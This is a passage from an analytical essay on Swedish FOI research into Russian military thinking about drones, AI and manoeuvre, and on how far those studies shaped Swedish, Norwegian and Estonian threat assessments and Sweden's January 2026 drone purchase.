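This helps explain why Russian writers look to technology to restore manoeuvre. According to the NATO Defense College's summary of their view, AI, drones and a more networked military could let Russia concentrate fire across the whole depth of the enemy's forces. Dispersed guns and missiles can hit the same area at once, so the army could mass firepower without massing troops. If it destroyed the enemy's drone crews, guns and reserves faster than the enemy could replace them, its troops could gather and advance.

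This plan is doubtful, partly because the enemy can adopt the same technology, and Ukraine has often done so first. An army also needs fresh troops to exploit a gap in the front. *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026), a report from the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS), argues that both sides have concentrated on technical measures and paid less attention to their inability to build up the reserves that a decisive victory would require.

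By mid-2026 the stalemate also seemed to be starting to shift in Ukraine's favour. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had expected Russia to try to rebuild a force capable of some mechanised manoeuvre. In June, ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026) reported that Russian gains were approaching net zero and that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones and reintroduced limited mechanised attacks. Neither army could yet manoeuvre on a large scale, so FOI's description still held. But if Ukraine's local successes grow, the technology that Russian writers hoped would help defeat Ukraine will have helped Ukrainian forces to manoeuvre again.

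### Mass or smaller, lighter units

FOI found a continuing debate in the Russian army between traditionalists, who want to keep the focus on mass and firepower, and reformers, who want smaller and lighter units. Nordic Defence Sector does not name the participants or give their arguments, but the war suggests what those arguments probably are.

In a war of attrition, the army that can replace its losses for longer has the advantage. SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War Part 3* (2025) describes a war between two armies with roughly equal technology, in which neither can concentrate its forces in secret, so numbers matter most. Russia can draw on a long tradition of mass mobilisation, and it has heavy bombs that small drones cannot replace. Traditionalists can also argue that a light unit that takes a village may be too weak to hold it.

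Reformers can reply that large units are easy to find and so lose soldiers before reaching the fighting. A small group is harder to spot, and with drones it can destroy targets that once required artillery. It also needs fewer vehicles and less fuel, which matters when drones are attacking supply roads.

The main question is how long drones will keep the battlefield transparent. If armies learn to shoot down or jam most drones, Russia will want large formations ready to exploit the opening. If they don't, such formations will mostly be targets. Russia might also combine small assault groups at the front with a very large army behind them to replace the dead and wounded.

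Many of the army's older priorities have survived the war. FOI found that the navy was still committed to Russia's ambition to be a great maritime power, with long-range cruise missiles as part of its non-nuclear deterrent. FOI also described a Russian discussion of how to restore Western "fear" of nuclear weapons, since threats had not fully deterred support for Ukraine. *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd, 2026) covers a separate FOI report on that subject (FOI-R--5935--SE) by Ian Anthony of the agency's nuclear weapons project. Anthony expects Russia to use rhetoric, exercises and published documents to create uncertainty about nuclear use.

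A 2025 study for CNA by Michael Petersen, Paul Schwartz and Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernandez covered Russian elite thinking on land, sea and air warfare after three years of war, and emphasised continuity. Jonsson emphasises a pivot instead, but the two views are compatible, because Russian strategists can accept positional warfare for now and still want what they wanted before 2022, an army that wins by manoeuvre. FOI's phrase "transitional war" fits this reading, since it implies that the fighting in Ukraine is a stage on the way to something else.

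### The Unmanned Systems Forces

Russia established its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of the armed forces in 2025. FOI saw the new branch as a product of the effort to restore manoeuvre through technology. Russia was also imitating Ukraine, which had formed unmanned assault companies at the beginning of 2023 and created its own branch in June 2024, according to OSW.

*The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a Hudson Institute report by Fried, describes Russia's early drone units as rigid and cut off from the troops at the front. An infantry company that needed a drone had to ask another organisation for one, which wasted the time that drones are supposed to save. By 2025 an elite unit, Rubikon, had streamlined Russian drone operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025*.

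A separate drone branch can train pilots to a common standard, buy equipment in bulk and spread the methods of units like Rubikon. By creating one, Russia accepted that drones need permanent specialists and their own budget. It did not have to choose between mass and lighter units, because it can add a drone branch to a mass army without changing the infantry. The branch's headquarters could still repeat the old mistake of keeping the best crews under central control.

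### What FOI and the other studies found about AI

FOI says little directly about AI. In the press account of the 2025 report, its only points on the subject are the forecast about autonomous targeting and the remark about human operators. In the account of the 2026 report, FOI discusses technological development and the new branch, but it is Jonsson who explicitly mentions AI, saying he expects Russia to link its weapons through AI and faster command systems.

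The most detailed evidence comes from Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by CSIS, which found that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies have larger and more varied data than closed military programmes, and they can retrain their models as customers use them. For example, a firm that makes drones for inspecting pipelines collects thousands of hours of footage in all weathers, which is useful for training software to recognise objects from the air. Bondar's finding is an important addition to FOI's 2021 primer, which described a system in which the state directs nearly everything.

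According to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a summary of the study, Russia takes existing AI tools, tests them in combat and then spreads what works. This supports Engvall's suggestion that battlefield testing could make up for scarce resources, at least for cheap drones. Some of these tools are widely available. In September 2026, the American company Anthropic identified a group of Russian developers who had used its Claude model to write software for a swarm of attack drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026). This is evidence of development, but it does not establish that such a swarm has flown in combat.

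CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* found that Russian doctrine gives AI two tasks, interpreting sensor data and helping commanders with forecasts and recommendations, while commanders keep formal authority. Software that analyses text, which a headquarters would need for orders and reports, lags behind because of immature designs and a shortage of certified programs. The networked army that the strategists Jonsson describes hope for would need command systems that work well, which cheap computers in drones do not provide. Nadibaidze thinks Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that. She also advises caution in reading Russian military journals, where authors often describe the army they would like to have.

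## How the studies entered Swedish and Nordic threat assessment

The Swedish government pays FOI to study Russia so that ministers, officials and military officers can judge threats better. It is hard to establish whether a particular study changed anyone's judgement.

Ordering a study is evidence that an official body wanted the findings, though officials may never read it. The Ministry of Defence ordered the 2019 forecast and Engvall's primer, MUST helped to order the espionage study, and the Armed Forces regularly order defence research. When an FOI researcher advises an official body in person, the findings at least reach the people who write policy, who may still ignore them. A citation is the best evidence because it ties an official judgement to a particular study. An official report that merely agrees with FOI is evidence of neither demand nor use, since its writers may have used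 the same Ukrainian reports or satellite pictures.

### The Defence Commission's interim report

In the Defence Commission (Försvarsberedningen), parliamentary parties and the government prepare long-term defence policy. *Skärpt läge*, its interim report of 12 June 2026, lists twelve specialists who assisted the members. Eight have the titles of ministry civil servants, and the others are two colonels, a military adviser and a chief legal officer. None has an FOI title. The Commission also heard experts, analysts and researchers whom it does not name, and some of them may well have come from FOI. FOI's findings could also have reached the Commission through the Ministry of Defence, to which FOI must report continuously. The published text would not show whether findings arrived by either route.

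The chapter on the security situation gives no source for its judgements about Russia's forces, although elsewhere it cites the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, for the finding that Sweden, Norway and Denmark gave the most military aid to Ukraine in 2025 relative to GDP. The official English excerpts, published by the Swedish Defence Commission (2026), do not mention FOI either. According to the excerpts, Sweden helped shape NATO's policy on Russia through its "expertise on Russia". FOI has a good deal of that expertise, but so do MUST and the diplomatic service.

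The Defence Commission (Försvarsberedningen) describes drones in the war much as FOI does. It sees a largely static front that favours the defender, where drones have changed how ground units behave and are organised. But it puts more weight on trenches, prepared positions and massed artillery, whereas FOI attributed the stalemate mainly to the transparent battlefield. The Commission also notes that both armies depend on digital and space-based services, many of them commercial, for intelligence, command and precision strikes.

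The Commission is more sceptical about long-range attacks. Over the past two years, Russia has increasingly used long-range weapons, from simple to advanced, mostly against civilian infrastructure. But air defences have improved on both sides, and the attacks have not broken Ukrainian resistance. The Commission also concludes that an army cannot afford to keep shooting down cheap weapons with expensive ones.

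The Commission treats AI as a technology that any army could use and does not estimate how much of it Russia has. Software that helps at each step from spotting a target to firing at it can find more targets and shorten the time between the two. AI can also sort information for a headquarters, which then needs fewer people. Near the front, a smaller staff is harder for the enemy to find. Drones that coordinate their own movements in a swarm need fewer pilots and can overwhelm a defence that could have dealt with them one at a time. The Commission considers countermeasures at least as important as acquiring such systems. These points are sensible but do not depend on research into Russia.

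The Commission says much more about how Russia is rebuilding its forces. It reports that more Russian soldiers are fighting in Ukraine than at any time since February 2022, despite heavy losses. Russia has begun to reorganise and expand its ground forces but can finish only after active fighting ends, so new large-scale ground operations may be one or more years away. Its air force, its navy outside the Black Sea and its long-range weapons are relatively unaffected. Russia is also forming new units in the Leningrad military district, and the Commission considers Russia well able to move forces from elsewhere in the country to Sweden's neighbourhood.

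The Commission calls parts of Russia's arms industry innovative, with a production capacity that most countries lack. Engvall took a less favourable view in 2021, describing a rigid system that relied on state orders. The Commission's view fits the later evidence about small drone companies better, so on this point at least the Commission did not simply repeat FOI's older work.

The Commission has asked to postpone its final report from 20 November 2026 to spring 2027. If it relied on FOI's wartime studies, it might cite them there.

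### MUST's reports for 2024 and 2025

MUST's *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual report 2025* do not mention FOI. This is weak evidence that MUST ignored FOI's research, because intelligence services seldom reveal their sources and MUST names hardly any in either report.

In the 2024 report, MUST discussed drones as a general technology that can carry anything from defibrillators to explosives and can use AI to make decisions without someone steering from the ground. It did not say whether Russia had such drones. Most of its discussion of AI concerned other dangers, such as convincing scam emails, malicious software and faked recordings. A year later, MUST wrote that Russia's extensive use of drones had changed the fighting at the front and further back and had put pressure on Ukraine's air defences. It mentioned AI only in connection with disinformation and with foreign, mainly Chinese, attempts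 to take control of technology companies. It did not mention the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Russia had established that year.

MUST's public reports contain very little about how far Russia has got with military AI. MUST's classified assessments may be quite different.

One passage in the 2024 report resembles FOI's research. MUST judged that Western components were essential for Russia's advanced weapons and that Russian intelligence services used front companies to buy them. Engvall had called electronics a potential bottleneck three years earlier. But MUST could easily have reached this conclusion without reading the primer, because it follows Russian technology procurement itself and RUSI had published findings on the foreign parts in Russian missiles by 2022.

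Both reports discuss at length how fast Russia can rebuild its forces. In 2024, MUST thought Russia could expand them within a few years but would need longer to improve their quality. In 2025, MUST thought Russia could carry out a limited attack near Sweden within a year, for example on infrastructure or single units. In three to five years it could fight larger units, seize border areas or blockade a coast. It would need more than five years before it could take large areas of land while controlling the sea and air. MUST expected most of the growth in Russian capability to come after 2030. The pace depends on the war, oil revenue, sanctions and relations with China.

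The Defence Commission's "one or more years" and MUST's "more than five years" measure different things. The Commission estimates how soon after active fighting in Ukraine ends Russia could start large ground operations again. MUST estimates how long after the end of 2025 it would take before Russia could conquer a lot of territory while also controlling the sea and air. An army may be able to start such a war years before it has a good chance of winning it, as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed.

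### The drone purchase of January 2026

On 12 January 2026 Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, announced that the country would spend four billion kronor ($437 million) on drones for all branches of its armed forces, according to AFP's *Sweden invests over $400 mn in military drones* (2026). The money covers reconnaissance, electronic warfare and long-range attack drones, as well as maritime drones for surveillance and mine clearance. Jonson expected delivery within two years. He also announced 1.3 billion kronor for space systems, including about ten military satellites meant to make the drones and cruise missiles more effective. A day earlier, Sweden had announced 15 billion kronor for ground-based air defence.

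Jonson told an annual defence conference that Europe now faced American unpredictability as well as a growing threat from Russia, and therefore had to take more responsibility for its own and Ukraine's security. AFP does not report that he mentioned FOI or any other research.

FOI's 2025 report on unmanned systems in ground combat preceded the purchase, but Sweden had already chosen this direction. Försvarsberedningen notes that the Defence Resolution of December 2024, the parliamentary decision that sets military policy for several years, called for a greater ability to use unmanned craft and defend against them. The purchase also differs from what the report covers. It includes maritime drones, which are not used in ground combat, and long-range attack drones, which differ from the small, simple ones whose effectiveness FOI stressed. The report may still have helped officials choose particular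 systems or justify the cost, but showing this would require evidence such as a procurement document that cites it.

In June the Swedish Defence Commission warned that drones go out of date so quickly that there is little reason to stockpile them. It compared buying them to buying a service, and wanted the government to change how it manages such purchases. The warning agrees with FOI's finding that a new drone can go from design to the front in weeks, though anyone following the war could have concluded the same. It also raises the question of whether the attack drones in the January purchase will still be useful after two years, since the enemy may have learned to jam their radios by then. The mine-clearing vessels may remain useful for longer.

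FOI has a clearer role in testing equipment. FMV, which buys equipment for the Swedish Armed Forces, planned a new kind of test week for 2026 with the Armed Forces, FOI and the Swedish Defence University. Companies receive a military problem in advance and test their products against it on one of FMV's ranges. They then demonstrate the products to soldiers, experts and representatives of allied countries, after which FMV can start procurement. FOI's engineers may therefore influence what Sweden buys without anyone consulting FOI's Russia analysts.

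### Norway and Estonia

Norway divides the work in much the same way as Sweden. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) studies the lessons of the war in Ukraine, while the Norwegian Intelligence Service publishes an annual threat assessment, *Focus*. The clearest links between FFI and FOI are between individual researchers. Tor Bukkvoll of FFI read draft chapters of FOI's 2011 forecast, and Una Hakvåg, also of FFI, reviewed the 2019 edition.

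Norwegian specialists therefore know FOI's work and have helped to improve it, but this does not show that the Norwegian government or its intelligence service relied on it. Agreement between the two institutes is also slightly weaker evidence that their conclusions are correct, because groups that read each other's drafts are more likely to share mistakes.

Official assessments in the region could be alike for reasons other than FOI's influence. Försvarsberedningen notes that Sweden's neighbours largely agree on security policy, and since December 2025 the same NATO headquarters, in Norfolk in the United States, has led all the Nordic countries at the operational level. MUST exchanges intelligence with allies and reports that the Swedish government would like to develop an intelligence academy with other Nordic countries. Any similarity between how *Focus 2026* and MUST describe the Russian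 army is at least as likely to come from shared intelligence as from reading FOI's studies.

Estonia's 2026 estimate of about 190 Russian unmanned systems battalions is more concrete than anything about drones in MUST's two reports. If each had 300 to 500 soldiers, a common size for a battalion, they would total 57,000 to 95,000 people. The actual number could be lower, because drone battalions may be smaller and military units are often far below full strength. Even so, the estimate supports FOI's view that Russia regards drones as a permanent part of its forces, though like any count of drones, it provides very little information about AI.

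### The misjudgement before the 2022 invasion

The Defence Commission praised Swedish expertise on Russia, but that expertise did not prevent Sweden from misjudging Russia before February 2022. MUST failed to warn that a full-scale invasion was coming.

MUST was responsible for this failure, not FOI. Its stated tasks include warning the government of changes in the threat, and it has secret intelligence to draw on. FOI's 2019 forecast covered ten years and could not have given a date, but anyone who took it seriously had good reason to worry about the troops on Ukraine's borders. Even the forecast's worst error, overrating the Russian army, should have made an invasion seem more likely, since an efficient army has a better chance of winning quickly.

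The objection is stronger when applied to the Swedish system as a whole. The Ministry of Defence had ordered and received a study that treated a Russian war as a serious possibility, yet Sweden was still taken by surprise. Good research on what Russia can do does not show whether its leaders will do it next month.

MUST does not discuss the misjudgement in its reports for 2024 or 2025, but Swedish officials now reason in a way that would have helped in 2022. Many Western analysts had doubted that Russia would invade because it seemed to have too few troops to occupy a country as large as Ukraine. In its 2024 report, MUST pointed out that an attack on a Baltic state might look unwise from Sweden, but that Russia's leaders decide by their own logic. The Swedish Defence Commission likewise thinks that Russia could test NATO fairly soon if political conditions looked favourable, even without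 the superiority in numbers that an attack traditionally requires.

Sweden is also setting up a civilian foreign intelligence service, which is due to start on 1 January 2027 and will take over some of MUST's tasks. MUST attributes the change to a changed threat, rapid technological development and a greater need for cooperation between agencies and countries. The failure of 2022 may also have played a part, but MUST does not list it as a reason.
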